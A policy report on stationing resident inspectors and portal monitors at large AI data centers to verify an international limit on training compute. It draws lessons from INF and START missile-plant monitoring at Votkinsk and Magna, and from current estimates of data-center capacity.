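# Continuous portal monitoring and resident inspectors at large AI data centers

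## What permanent inspection would mean at an AI data center

Under permanent inspection, foreign or international inspectors would stay at a large AI data center around the clock, rather than visiting occasionally, to check that its operator keeps to an agreement on AI. No treaty provides for this yet. The model comes from nuclear arms control. Starting in 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, with the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia. Researchers who want an international limit on training powerful AI models have proposed something similar for the data centers where that training happens. Monitoring a data center differs from monitoring a missile plant, however, and the differences determine how much of the earlier method would be useful.

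### The chips and the limit on their work

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers. There are tens of thousands in the world, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect only a small fraction of them to house accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs. In those that do, each server contains several accelerators, each rack holds several servers, and fast cables join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. Most of the remaining equipment supplies electricity or removes heat.

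In this report, "the example site" means a hypothetical campus that draws 1 gigawatt. At 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including overhead, it runs 400,000 accelerators. If each performs 10^15 useful operations per second, the campus performs 4 × 10^20 per second. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

An AI data center's chips can do two kinds of work. Training produces or improves a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty whose definition of training includes the first pass over a large dataset, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute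 (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Most chips that run models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research, so an operator's assurance that a hall of chips does only inference needs checking.

A compute threshold limits a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, bans further training of an existing model above 10^23, and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22. These thresholds are low enough to ban a run the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With every chip on one run, the example site would pass 10^22 in 25 seconds and 10^24 in about 42 minutes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest models of 2024 at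 around 10^25 FLOP, which the site would reach in about seven hours.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the number of training operations as a proxy for danger. A fixed limit becomes less effective over time because better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation. The paper cites a historical saving of about threefold a year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 within three years to hold ability constant.

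An agreement would be built on chips because people can copy the other inputs to training, data and algorithms, almost for free and hide them on a drive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the reasons chips are easier to control: frontier AI requires them, large clusters are hard to hide, a state can withhold them, their capacity is measurable, and few firms make or own them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Counting chips also provides a way to enforce a limit on operations. The MIRI draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At their rated speed, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations.

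### Ways of checking

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define verification as any process that lets the parties to an agreement judge whether the others comply. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) complains that writers on AI tend to mix the two traditions of nuclear verification. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks inside states to confirm that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. In the other, rival states check each other's compliance with an arms-control treaty, using methods that range from extremely intrusive, as under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, to entirely remote. Inspectors stationed at a data center by a rival government belong to the arms-control tradition. Inspectors working for an international agency would draw on both traditions.

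The forms of checking differ in who is at the site and when. In the table, the host state is the state where the site is located, and a declared site is one the host has reported under the agreement.

| Form | How it works | What it can show at a data center | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | A state uses its own satellites, sensors and intelligence from outside | Construction, cooling equipment, heat, power supply | Little about what the chips compute |
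| Periodic visits | A team arrives on a schedule or at short notice, checks and leaves | Chip counts and identifiers, records, traces of tampering | No direct view between visits |
| Challenge inspection | A party that suspects a violation demands a visit, often to an undeclared site | Whether the suspected site holds chips | Someone must first have a lead |
| Unattended instruments | Seals, cameras and meters record with nobody present | An opened cabinet, power draw over time | Both sides must trust the device |
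| Portal monitoring | Continuous watch over the exits and the fence | Each accelerator that enters or leaves | Nothing about computation inside |
| Resident inspectors | People live at or near the site and keep a watch on duty at all hours | Irregularities as they happen, and the answer to an alarm within minutes | They see only what the host opens to them |

Most of these measures have precedents. Wasil and colleagues cite the 18 on-site inspections a year that New START allowed, the short-notice inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the IAEA's numbered seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests power meters that detect tampering and report remotely.

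The missile plants had both portal monitoring and resident inspectors, a combination that treaty texts call "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring". The two can be separated. Operators in another country could watch a gate through cameras and scanners, and resident inspectors could work among the racks while machines monitor the gate. A designer has to decide on each separately, because they bring different benefits and the host will object to them for different reasons.

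### Custody of chips and use of chips

Inspectors at a data center may have to establish both custody and use. Custody means that the chips they counted are still where they counted them, with none added, removed or altered. To establish use, inspectors have to determine what work those chips have done, and in particular whether any of it was a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart treat the two as separate goals with separate tools.

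A forbidden missile had to leave the plant through a gate, so inspectors watching the gate were watching for the violation itself. A forbidden training run moves no object, because the chips stay in their racks and the product is a file of parameters that can leave by fiber-optic cable. Scher and Thiergart mention that inspectors might want to monitor network traffic at the boundary for this reason, but they leave this monitoring out of their scheme for locating chips.

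Custody limits how much the site can compute. The example site can perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations a day. A run of 10^24 operations would use less than 3 percent of one day's capacity, or about 0.1 percent of a month's if the operator spread it out. To show that no such run took place, the operator has to account for nearly all of the chips' time. That requires workload evidence, which a guard at the gate cannot supply. Workload evidence is anything that shows what the chips computed, such as logs, network traffic, power draw, or samples of the work that a verifier runs again. Wasil and colleagues likewise think data center inspections will probably need chips that keep activity logs to catch an unauthorized run.

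Physical presence reveals more about how chips are used in two situations. The first is a shutdown, when an inspector can confirm that the power is off and the chips therefore can't train anything. The second is an agreement that divides the chips into small groups, of 128 for example, with fast links inside each group and only slow links out. Scher and Thiergart expect such a group to be able to run text inference but to be poorly suited to joining other groups in a large training run. Inspectors and cameras could check the cabling without reading any code, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a change in training methods could make the limit ineffective.

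Monitoring the custody and use of chips at a declared site does not cover chips elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification problem into checking that declared computation is what the operator says it is and meets the rules, that known data centers run no undeclared computation, and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A resident team can help with known sites, but for hidden ones a state still depends on intelligence, chip tracking and challenge inspections.

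### The proposals for a permanent presence

In a survey of ten verification methods, Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require continuous monitoring of certain facilities, with inspectors "present at facilities at all times" to catch violations such as hardware tampering. They cite START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as the precedent and would extend the method to chip factories. They do not work out how many inspectors a site needs or which rooms those inspectors may enter.

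Scher and Thiergart worry that routine visits might be too infrequent to catch an operator who moves chips out and uses them elsewhere. They propose "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring", a term from treaties, in which everything that enters or leaves, especially chips, would pass through portals that the parties monitor jointly. They think the fences and cameras that data centers already have would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them, and they would add cameras inside, pointed at the chips. Their scheme is meant to keep track of the chips and does not require inspectors to live at the site.

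Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of joint portals as high, meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and estimate that the portals would take less than two years to design and put in place. The rating assumes worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the work of possibly thousands of people. They call these "very optimistic assumptions" and have low confidence in most of their estimates. According to MIRI's later, more optimistic summary, inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if they had physical access. That is plausible for cameras, but Scher and Thiergart's longer, more tentative estimate is a better guide to setting up a working post at a campus with 400,000 accelerators.

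The MIRI draft treaty gives inspectors more power. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may start only after inspectors representing the United States and China, "physically present at the training facility", approve it in writing, and either side may refuse. This does not quite require permanent presence, since an inspector could fly in to sign. But Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to chips in the early years, until chips can carry their own tamper-resistant monitoring, because they doubt that anyone can robustly verify chip use without that access.

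These proposals are less independent than they look. Aaron Scher is an author of two of them, and Peter Barnett co-wrote the survey and worked on the draft treaty. The proposals show that people who have thought hard about verification consider permanent presence worth having, but they are not evidence that it would work at a data center.

### Verification in late 2026

As of December 2026, there is no AI treaty for permanent inspectors to verify, and the tools for reading workloads are still in development. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data center computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expected a determined state to get around both chip-based checks and external sensors until much more research is done. They thought whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could offer some assurance sooner. The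 UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief records wide disagreement among its experts about hardware that could verify AI work between states. The optimists estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists called it impossible.

Work has picked up since. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers building such technology, and one developer, in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, calls for many more teams to join. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in proving that monitored chips run only inference on permitted models. This is arguably easier than proving that a training run stayed under its limit, but she warns against relying on it alone.

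For now, the case for inspectors rests partly on the lack of anything better. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites.

### Detection, host tolerance and cost

A permanent post has to pass three tests: detection, host tolerance and cost.

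Detection is the chance that a forbidden run is discovered in time. Wasil and colleagues ask for reliable warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification and enforcement together should make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by stretching a prohibited run to more than 100 times its normal length. At the example site, a 42-minute run made 100 times longer would still take less than three days, so inspectors who need a week to notice a violation are too slow for a threshold as low as 10^24.

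Host tolerance is the willingness of the host state to admit inspectors and keep admitting them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections provided assurance but also opportunities for espionage, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley expects the same problem with AI, where each added measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value. A resident team is at the site every day of the year. Tolerance can change, however, since the Soviet Union accepted a resident team a quarter of a century after refusing seven visits a year. Panda considers politics to have been the main obstacle to nuclear verification all along.

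Permanent inspection would require spending on salaries, housing and equipment. It would also cause delays at the gate, and the host might have to give up some computing so that inspectors can be sure of their findings. The lost computing could be a far greater burden than the rest. If inspectors can confirm only that machines are off, 400,000 accelerators at the example site would have to sit idle to give them that assurance.

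## How inspectors watched missile factories at Votkinsk, Magna and under START

The first monitoring post at a missile plant was set up because one Soviet factory had assembled a missile that was now banned and still assembled one that was permitted. The INF Treaty, which took effect on June 1, 1988, banned all ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. These included the SS-20, which NTI's *INF Treaty*, a reference page from a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, describes as a Soviet weapon with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20s within three years and build no more. But the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, which had assembled them, stayed open because it also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted.

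### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles each left the plant in a canister inside a special railcar. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history put online by the Federation of American Scientists, their first stages looked alike, their canisters were close in size and weight, and their railcars were similar. The clearest difference was in the upper part of the missile. The second stage of the two-stage SS-20 was 2.87 meters long, while that of the three-stage SS-25 was 3.07 meters long. American inspectors therefore had to detect a difference of 20 centimeters, about 7 percent, inside a closed canister.

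The two governments later agreed that a measurement of a banned missile could differ from the declared figure by up to 3 percent. A second stage could therefore measure as much as 2.96 meters and still count as an SS-20's. The SS-25's second stage was 11 centimeters longer than that, so inspectors could tell the two apart by length.

During the negotiations, the Soviet side announced that it would go on building missiles "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the SS-20, and it named Votkinsk as the plant to watch. Soviet negotiators also proposed that American inspectors weigh, measure and image any railcar big enough and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans still worried that an SS-20 might leave in an SS-25 canister, so the treaty also gave them the right to look inside eight canisters a year.

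### What the inspectors could do

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant on the other's territory, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the exits and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant. The Soviet plant was still assembling some of the country's most modern missiles, so workers there could in principle have assembled an SS-20 indoors without the Americans knowing. The inspectors would have had a chance to find it only when someone tried to ship it out.

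Portal monitoring could work only if nothing large could leave by another route. The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed at most two exits besides the main portal and required sensors on them. It also barred aircraft from landing inside the fence except in an emergency. At Votkinsk, one rail line and one road came out at the portal, and there was no other exit. If the Soviets opened one, the Americans could install a second set of instruments there.

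The American compound covered about two and a half acres and stood 50 yards in front of the plant's main exit, beside the railway and the road. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* reports that from their first day in July 1988, the Americans patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter and checked every road vehicle and railcar that came out. A duty officer and three inspectors worked each shift, and American policy had inspectors work in pairs. By 1991, shifts at the monitoring station lasted 12 hours, and the team's nurse worked them too.

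Inspectors had to tell their hosts before each patrol, and they could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved, or tried to move, anything over or through it. The advance warning meant that patrols could not surprise the hosts, but this probably mattered little at Votkinsk, because a gap wide enough for a missile stage would be difficult to hide from anyone walking the fence.

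Within three days of the end of each month, the team leader gave the hosts a report in English and Russian. It recorded how many vehicles carrying declared missiles had left the plant and what the inspectors had measured. The team leader and a Soviet escort both signed it, and the hosts could add comments. Each government kept a copy, so both would have the same figures if they later disagreed about compliance.

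### From declaration to clearance

The two governments set out the detailed procedure used at Votkinsk in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* of December 1989. The Federation of American Scientists hosts a copy online.

1. At least 30 minutes before a large vehicle reached the portal, the plant told the inspectors when it would arrive and whether it held a missile as big and heavy as an SS-20, or more so. A vehicle was large if the railcar, or the cargo section of a truck, was at least 14 meters long.
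2. The inspectors operated the traffic lights and barriers and let vehicles through at no more than 10 kilometers an hour. Infrared beams on both sides of the road and track measured each one as it passed. Anything shorter than 14 meters could go.
3. If the plant had declared that a long vehicle held no missile, the hosts opened it for the inspectors to look inside. If they saw a crate or a covered object large enough to hold a missile, the hosts had to demonstrate that it did not.
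4. If the plant had declared a missile, the hosts opened the railcar, and the inspectors looked in and measured the canister. The hosts then closed the railcar and moved it to CargoScan, an X-ray machine that imaged part of the missile's second stage.
5. Up to eight times a year, the inspectors could also ask the hosts to open the front of a canister, so that they could see the missile itself. The missile stayed inside.

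The original protocol also included weighing. The memorandum dropped weighing at both plants and relied on size alone, although either side could bring it back with six months' notice.

The inspectors chose which eight canisters to open, and the plant could not know their choices in advance. The chance of catching a banned missile depended on how many missiles left the plant. Suppose 80 left in a year and one was an SS-20. Eight random openings would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67 percent. Openings alone could therefore make a production run of banned missiles risky, but they would probably miss a single one. Inspectors also had a reason to keep one opening in reserve, since the plant would know when the year's eight had been used. CargoScan removed this weakness because it examined every declared missile.

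### How CargoScan worked

CargoScan resembled an airport baggage scanner large enough for a railcar. A linear accelerator produced short pulses of X-rays, 50 or 60 a second depending on the local power supply, and an array of detectors recorded the X-rays that passed through the railcar. The beam was tall and thin, about a centimeter wide where it met the railcar, and stayed still while a cable pulled the railcar past it at 15 to 18 centimeters a second. Each pixel of the image covered 7.2 millimeters, so the 20-centimeter difference between the two missiles' second stages spanned about 28 pixels.

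The Soviets wanted the Americans to see little more than the length of the stage, so the memorandum limited the image to the second stage plus 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other, 3.39 meters in all. Within that length, CargoScan could record only strips along the top and bottom of the missile, leaving out a band 139 centimeters high in the middle. The strips had to include the four points where the motor casing began to curve inward at its ends, and inspectors used the distance between those points to determine the length. At the slower speed, the exposure took about 23 seconds.

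Soviet escorts did not have to take the machine's limits on trust:

- They marked the places on the outside of the railcar where the beam had to go on and off.
- They supplied the figures for setting the height of the detectors, and could shield the parts of the missile that the Americans had no right to image.
- They fixed small radiation sensors to the railcar, inside and outside the permitted zone, and both sides read them after every scan.
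- They could use their own equipment to record when the X-rays came on and how strong they were.

If the scan had covered too much, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, and then start again.

The memorandum also covered breakdowns of CargoScan. If the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan, unless the hosts or an outside event had caused the failure. In that case, the railcar had to wait until the machine worked. The Soviets thus had nothing to gain by damaging it, and the Americans could not hold up shipments with unreliable equipment. An instrument that reads workloads in a data center would need a similar rule. Its task would also be similar, since it would have to reveal the size or type of a computation while hiding the model and its data.

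### The Soviet post at Magna

The United States was not assembling any missile that resembled a banned one, so the treaty let Soviet inspectors monitor a former source of parts, Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had produced rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile from 1982 to 1987. The official history describes the choice as a matter of reciprocity.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Magna site covered 185 acres inside a two-mile fence, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out every week. It had a portal and two other exits. The Soviet inspectors watched every departing vehicle and walked the fence at random times. They were looking for the first stage of a Pershing II, which they took to be 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. Any vehicle that could hold one had to leave by a specially built road to the portal, where the inspectors checked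 its load with a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod. In December 1989 the memorandum reduced the assumed length to 3.25 meters.

Soviet inspectors had no X-ray machine at Magna, because the memorandum excluded one unless either government decided to end that arrangement. In return, they could look directly at every missile or stage above the size limit and measure it, and they wore anti-static suits to examine rocket motors that had left the plant. In one sense this was more intrusive than CargoScan, which left the canister shut. Both methods let inspectors check what the treaty required.

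Safety limited some inspections. Trucks carrying explosives such as nitroglycerin drove out without stopping. The Soviets could measure each type of truck once. After that, they received half an hour's notice and identified the truck by sight. They did not measure passenger cars, which were too small to matter.

### Twenty-one months to full operation

The inspectors at Votkinsk at first took measurements by hand. Over the following winter, they and Soviet engineers laid cables and poured foundations, and in January 1989 the U.S. Air Force flew in ten loads of cargo in temperatures of 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. By June 1989 the traffic lights, cameras, computers and infrared beams were working, and the team had moved from a hotel in the city to new dormitories beside the gate.

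CargoScan took longer. In June 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, and the Americans had to ship the equipment and test it for safety. Soviet officials then had to approve the equipment and how the Americans would operate it. The Federation reports that the modules were in place by mid-November and that the X-ray source arrived in January 1990. Regular scanning began only at the end of March, after a dispute that, according to Lifflander (2015), was about whether the machine was ready.

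By then the post had existed for almost 21 months. The treaty had obliged each host to ensure that the other side could set up a permanent system within six months of June 1988, so the main instrument came about 16 months late. The U.S. government did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational without it. Until it arrived, inspectors could tell which kind of missile a canister held only when the canister was opened.

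The two sides spent some of this time agreeing on rules. A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, met in Geneva from June 1988 to settle questions about the treaty, and portal monitoring was one of its main subjects for the first year and a half. When inspectors raised a problem at the gate, their governments considered it and the commission negotiated an answer. The memorandum of December 21, 1989, recorded the results. It listed the monitoring equipment by maker and model, including the printers, and specified which side would provide the lighting at each plant. Patrols could use only radios that worked on a single agreed frequency. The inspecting side had to supply an inventory at least ten days before a cargo of equipment arrived, and the hosts could send back any device that could be used for anything other than inspections.

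One provision made these detailed rules easier to work with. If the two sides reached a preliminary agreement on a different procedure that achieved the same result, they could use it at once, before the commission in Geneva had approved it. Without this provision, a small problem at the gate might have gone unresolved for months.

The Votkinsk timetable is the best available check on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than two years for joint portals at data centers. The Votkinsk portal took 22 months from the treaty's entry into force, even though its instrument used known technology and measured a single length. Inspectors with measuring tapes were at work within about five weeks. An AI agreement could probably have inspectors at the gate just as quickly, but its designers should expect them to work for a long time without their most important instrument.

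### The START version

START took effect on December 5, 1994, and limited long-range nuclear weapons without abolishing them. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), part of the Pentagon, ran the American monitoring posts. Its 2007 fact sheet, *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, lists three plants where the treaty provided for monitoring. The table shows these plants alongside the two INF posts.

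| Plant and treaty | Missile that mattered | Who had the right to watch | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk, Russia (INF) | SS-20, banned | United States | July 1988 to May 31, 2001 |
| Magna, Utah (INF) | Pershing II, banned | Soviet Union, then Russia | July 1988 to May 31, 2001 |
| Votkinsk, Russia (START) | SS-25 and SS-27, limited | United States | January 1995 to 2009 |
| Pavlograd, Ukraine (START) | SS-24, limited | United States | January to May 31, 1995 |
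| Promontory, Utah (START) | Peacekeeper, limited | Russia | Right lapsed April 27, 2001 |

The monitoring post at Pavlograd closed after about five months because the United States and Ukraine agreed to end monitoring there, although the plant could still be inspected on suspicion. Russia's right to run a post at Promontory ended a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the Peacekeeper. The INF Treaty had a similar clause. After the second year, if the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that resembled a banned one, both sides would lose the right to monitor until assembly resumed.

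START did not allow X-ray imaging. The monitors, as the treaty called these inspectors, measured each canister, inspected it visually, and recorded a unique identifier that the manufacturer had to put on every SS-25 and SS-27. The change suits a treaty that limits missiles instead of banning a type, because inspectors need to count missiles reliably rather than recognize a forbidden one. The identifier helps them avoid counting the same missile twice. An agreement that let a data center keep a declared stock of accelerators would also require a reliable count.

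The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment each side could install, whether or not it did. At the portal, a road sensor or an infrared beam would alert the monitors to an approaching vehicle. Traffic lights and a barrier would hold it while beams, or cameras trained on a measuring rod, showed its length. The monitors could also weigh road vehicles on scales supplied by the host. Vehicles too small to contain a missile could pass, but the monitors could stop and inspect larger ones. If a large vehicle arrived at another road exit, the host had to send it to the portal. The Americans could seal unused exits and check the seals before the host reopened an exit.

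START also gave the monitors more ways to watch the fence, which the INF inspectors had mainly done by walking around it. Under Annex 9, the Americans could put up cameras along the whole perimeter, no more than 50 meters apart, with lights and motion detectors. A fence as long as the one at Votkinsk would need about 94 cameras. The Soviet design used a sensing cable, attached to the mesh in sections of up to 500 meters, to show the operations center where someone had disturbed the fence.

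All these signals traveled to the operations center through cables on the host's territory, where somebody might tamper with them or substitute false ones. Annex 9 therefore provided for devices that confirmed the signals were genuine. However, the monitors had to leave their data unencrypted when they sent it onward by telephone or satellite, so the host could read everything that left the post and check that they were transmitting nothing else. The two rules would be worth copying together at a data center, where a host will worry at least as much about what the inspectors' equipment sends home.

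The INF posts closed on May 31, 2001, because the treaty had granted inspection rights for only 13 years, although the ban itself had no time limit. *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000), from the U.S. government news service Washington File, reports that the two countries signed an agreement in December 2000 to end the monitoring. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START until 2009, but they no longer had the right to X-ray what left the plant.

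### Why watching the gate was enough

The method depended on the missiles being large. A banned missile could not fit in anything shorter than 14 meters, so the inspectors at Votkinsk could let every ordinary truck and short railcar pass and concentrate on the few long ones. Magna had a lower length limit and more traffic, but Soviet inspectors there could still handle hundreds of vehicles a week in the same way, using cameras and a tape measure. If the treaty had banned something as small as a guidance chip, inspectors would have had to search even the small containers that people carried.

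Having few exits also made monitoring easier. With one rail line, one road and a fence that two inspectors could walk around, a team of at most 30 could keep watch day and night in shifts. A plant with a dozen gates would have needed either more inspectors or a host willing to close most of the gates, which is why the protocol set a maximum number of gates.

Finally, the second stages of the permitted and forbidden missiles differed in length by 20 centimeters, which an instrument could measure from outside the canister. This let the Soviets prove which missile was inside while keeping most of its design secret. If the stages had been equally long, CargoScan's images could not have distinguished the two missiles unless the Soviets had agreed to let it show more.

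A data center can be built with few exits, so an inspection post there could copy the layout of Votkinsk quite closely. It could still lack most of what made monitoring at Votkinsk work, because one person can carry an accelerator and a training run doesn't pass through a gate.

### What the record says about cheating

The Federation of American Scientists publishes the part of the official history that covers the years up to May 1991. That part reports no banned missile at either gate, and neither does DTRA's later fact sheet. The history concludes that, apart from the dispute over CargoScan, monitoring at both plants became what the negotiators had intended.

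The clean inspection record does not show whether the inspectors deterred the Soviet Union from building more SS-20s. They would have found nothing if their presence had made it abandon plans to build the missiles, but also if it had never intended to build them. To tell which happened, a historian would need evidence of what Soviet leaders planned, or a comparable factory that nobody watched.

The Soviet Union seems to have had little reason to cheat. It was destroying its existing SS-20s under the same treaty, with American inspectors present, and a few secret replacements would have added little to its large force of permitted intercontinental missiles. Cheating would, however, have been easier in the months before CargoScan than afterward. No evidence has emerged that anyone cheated during that time, though with only eight openings a year the inspectors might well have missed a single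 missile.

The record is stronger evidence against a third possibility, that the plant regularly shipped SS-20s through the gate after March 1990, because CargoScan would very likely have detected them. CargoScan could not have detected assembly at another site, and a government that wanted to cheat had good reason to avoid the one factory with American inspectors outside it. The post at Votkinsk may still have been valuable, since it would have forced a cheater to find another plant and risk discovery by satellites or spies, but the monthly reports would not have shown that benefit.

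In 2014, 13 years after the INF posts closed, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied the charge. According to The Insider, the American case rested on test launches that the United States said it had tracked, using sources that included satellite imagery and intercepted flight data. Even if the INF inspectors had still been at Votkinsk, they would have been looking for a different weapon, because the rules for the gate there applied to ballistic missiles.

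## Choosing which data centers get permanent inspectors

The INF Treaty placed permanent inspectors at one plant in each country. Accelerators sit in hundreds of data centers, so an AI agreement would need a rule for which ones get permanent inspectors. Negotiators could require inspectors at every site above a certain size, at a fixed number of the largest sites, or at the sites whose internal networks allow large training runs.

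A size rule applies equally to all operators and automatically covers a new campus once it grows past the threshold. However, nobody could say in advance how many posts the rule would require, and an operator could avoid inspectors by building just below the threshold.

A fixed number of posts would settle the size of the inspectorate from the start and make reciprocity simple, since the United States and China could each host, say, five. But five posts might cover a large share of one country's computing and very little of the other's, and both shares would shrink as the industry grew.

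Choosing sites by how their chips are networked would put inspectors where the forbidden activity is possible. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a prototype that caps the bandwidth between chips to allow inference but prevent large training runs. It withstood basic attempts to get around it, including the use of DiLoCo, a training method that needs little communication. A site with such caps might need only periodic visits. But satellite images don't show how a hall is wired, and the host could replace the cables between visits, so inspectors would have to check the wiring themselves and leave instruments behind. The network rule therefore seems more useful for releasing large sites from permanent inspection than for selecting them.

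### How many large sites there are, and where

The most detailed public count of AI data centers comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates their size from satellite images, permits and other public sources. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts (their IT power). Cooling and other overhead brought the total to 20.4 gigawatts.

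Only two sites had more than 1 gigawatt of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns, had 1,246 megawatts, and Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037. If the rule also counted overhead, Oracle's Stargate campus for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, would probably pass 1 gigawatt.

The number of sites above 100 megawatts is less certain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally lists sites that will have at least about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, with a lower cutoff outside the United States. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which uses Epoch's data, showed 76 sites operating and 20 under construction in mid-November. The operating sites average about 200 megawatts, and probably several dozen of them exceed 100 today. Epoch may have missed others.

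Most of the sites on the list are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The five largest are all American. Only three of the top 60 are in China, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch's data, warns that the low Chinese number reflects what outsiders can verify, so it is weak evidence about where computing is located. Still, the Chinese sites that Epoch has found are much smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the threshold for permanent inspectors were 1 gigawatt, every known site that qualified would be in the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

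Epoch measures computing in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated speed of one H100, or about 10^15 operations a second. In September it estimated that the 86 sites it then covered held 44 percent of the world's AI computing. Globaia (2026) puts those sites at 13.9 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 32 million. Liang gives a July figure of 12 million at over 60 sites, or 27 percent of the world total, which implies a total of 44 million, so neither share is precise. Using the lower total, the two gigawatt-scale sites hold about 7 percent of the world's AI computing and the five largest sites about 15 percent, so permanent inspectors at all five would leave roughly 85 percent uncovered.

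These numbers will soon be out of date. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch expects five sites to exceed 1.5 gigawatts by 2028. The largest would be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 gigawatts.

A size rule also needs a suitable unit. In the data that Globaia copied from Epoch, Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei and CoreWeave's at Dalton, Georgia, each have about 32,000 H100-equivalents. Zhangbei needs 169 megawatts of IT power and Dalton only 28, because Zhangbei uses the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A 100-megawatt rule would therefore put inspectors at Zhangbei but not at Dalton. China would probably insist on measuring computing capacity instead, which would treat the two sites equally.

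Outside estimates could not settle whether a site near the threshold qualifies. Epoch says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so a site like New Carlisle, estimated at 1,037 megawatts, could easily have 750 or 1,400. The parties would have to declare the IT power of their sites and let inspectors check the figures.

### Checking the example site against real campuses

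The example site's figures are close to Abilene's. In the table, total power for the real sites is their IT power plus the 20 to 40 percent that Epoch normally allows for overhead. Useful speed is 40 percent of rated speed.

| | Example site | Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | 1,000 MW | 990 to 1,150 MW | about 1,240 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 1.0 million | 1.02 million | 0.82 million |
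| Useful operations per second | 4.0 × 10^20 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^20 |

Abilene has about 400,000 chips, the same number as the example site, if its chips resemble the Nvidia B200s at CoreWeave's site in Norway, which are each worth about 2.5 H100s. New Carlisle does about a fifth less computing than Abilene and uses a quarter more power. Amazon also deploys its own Trainium chips there, so inspectors moving from Abilene would have to learn to recognize and count different hardware.

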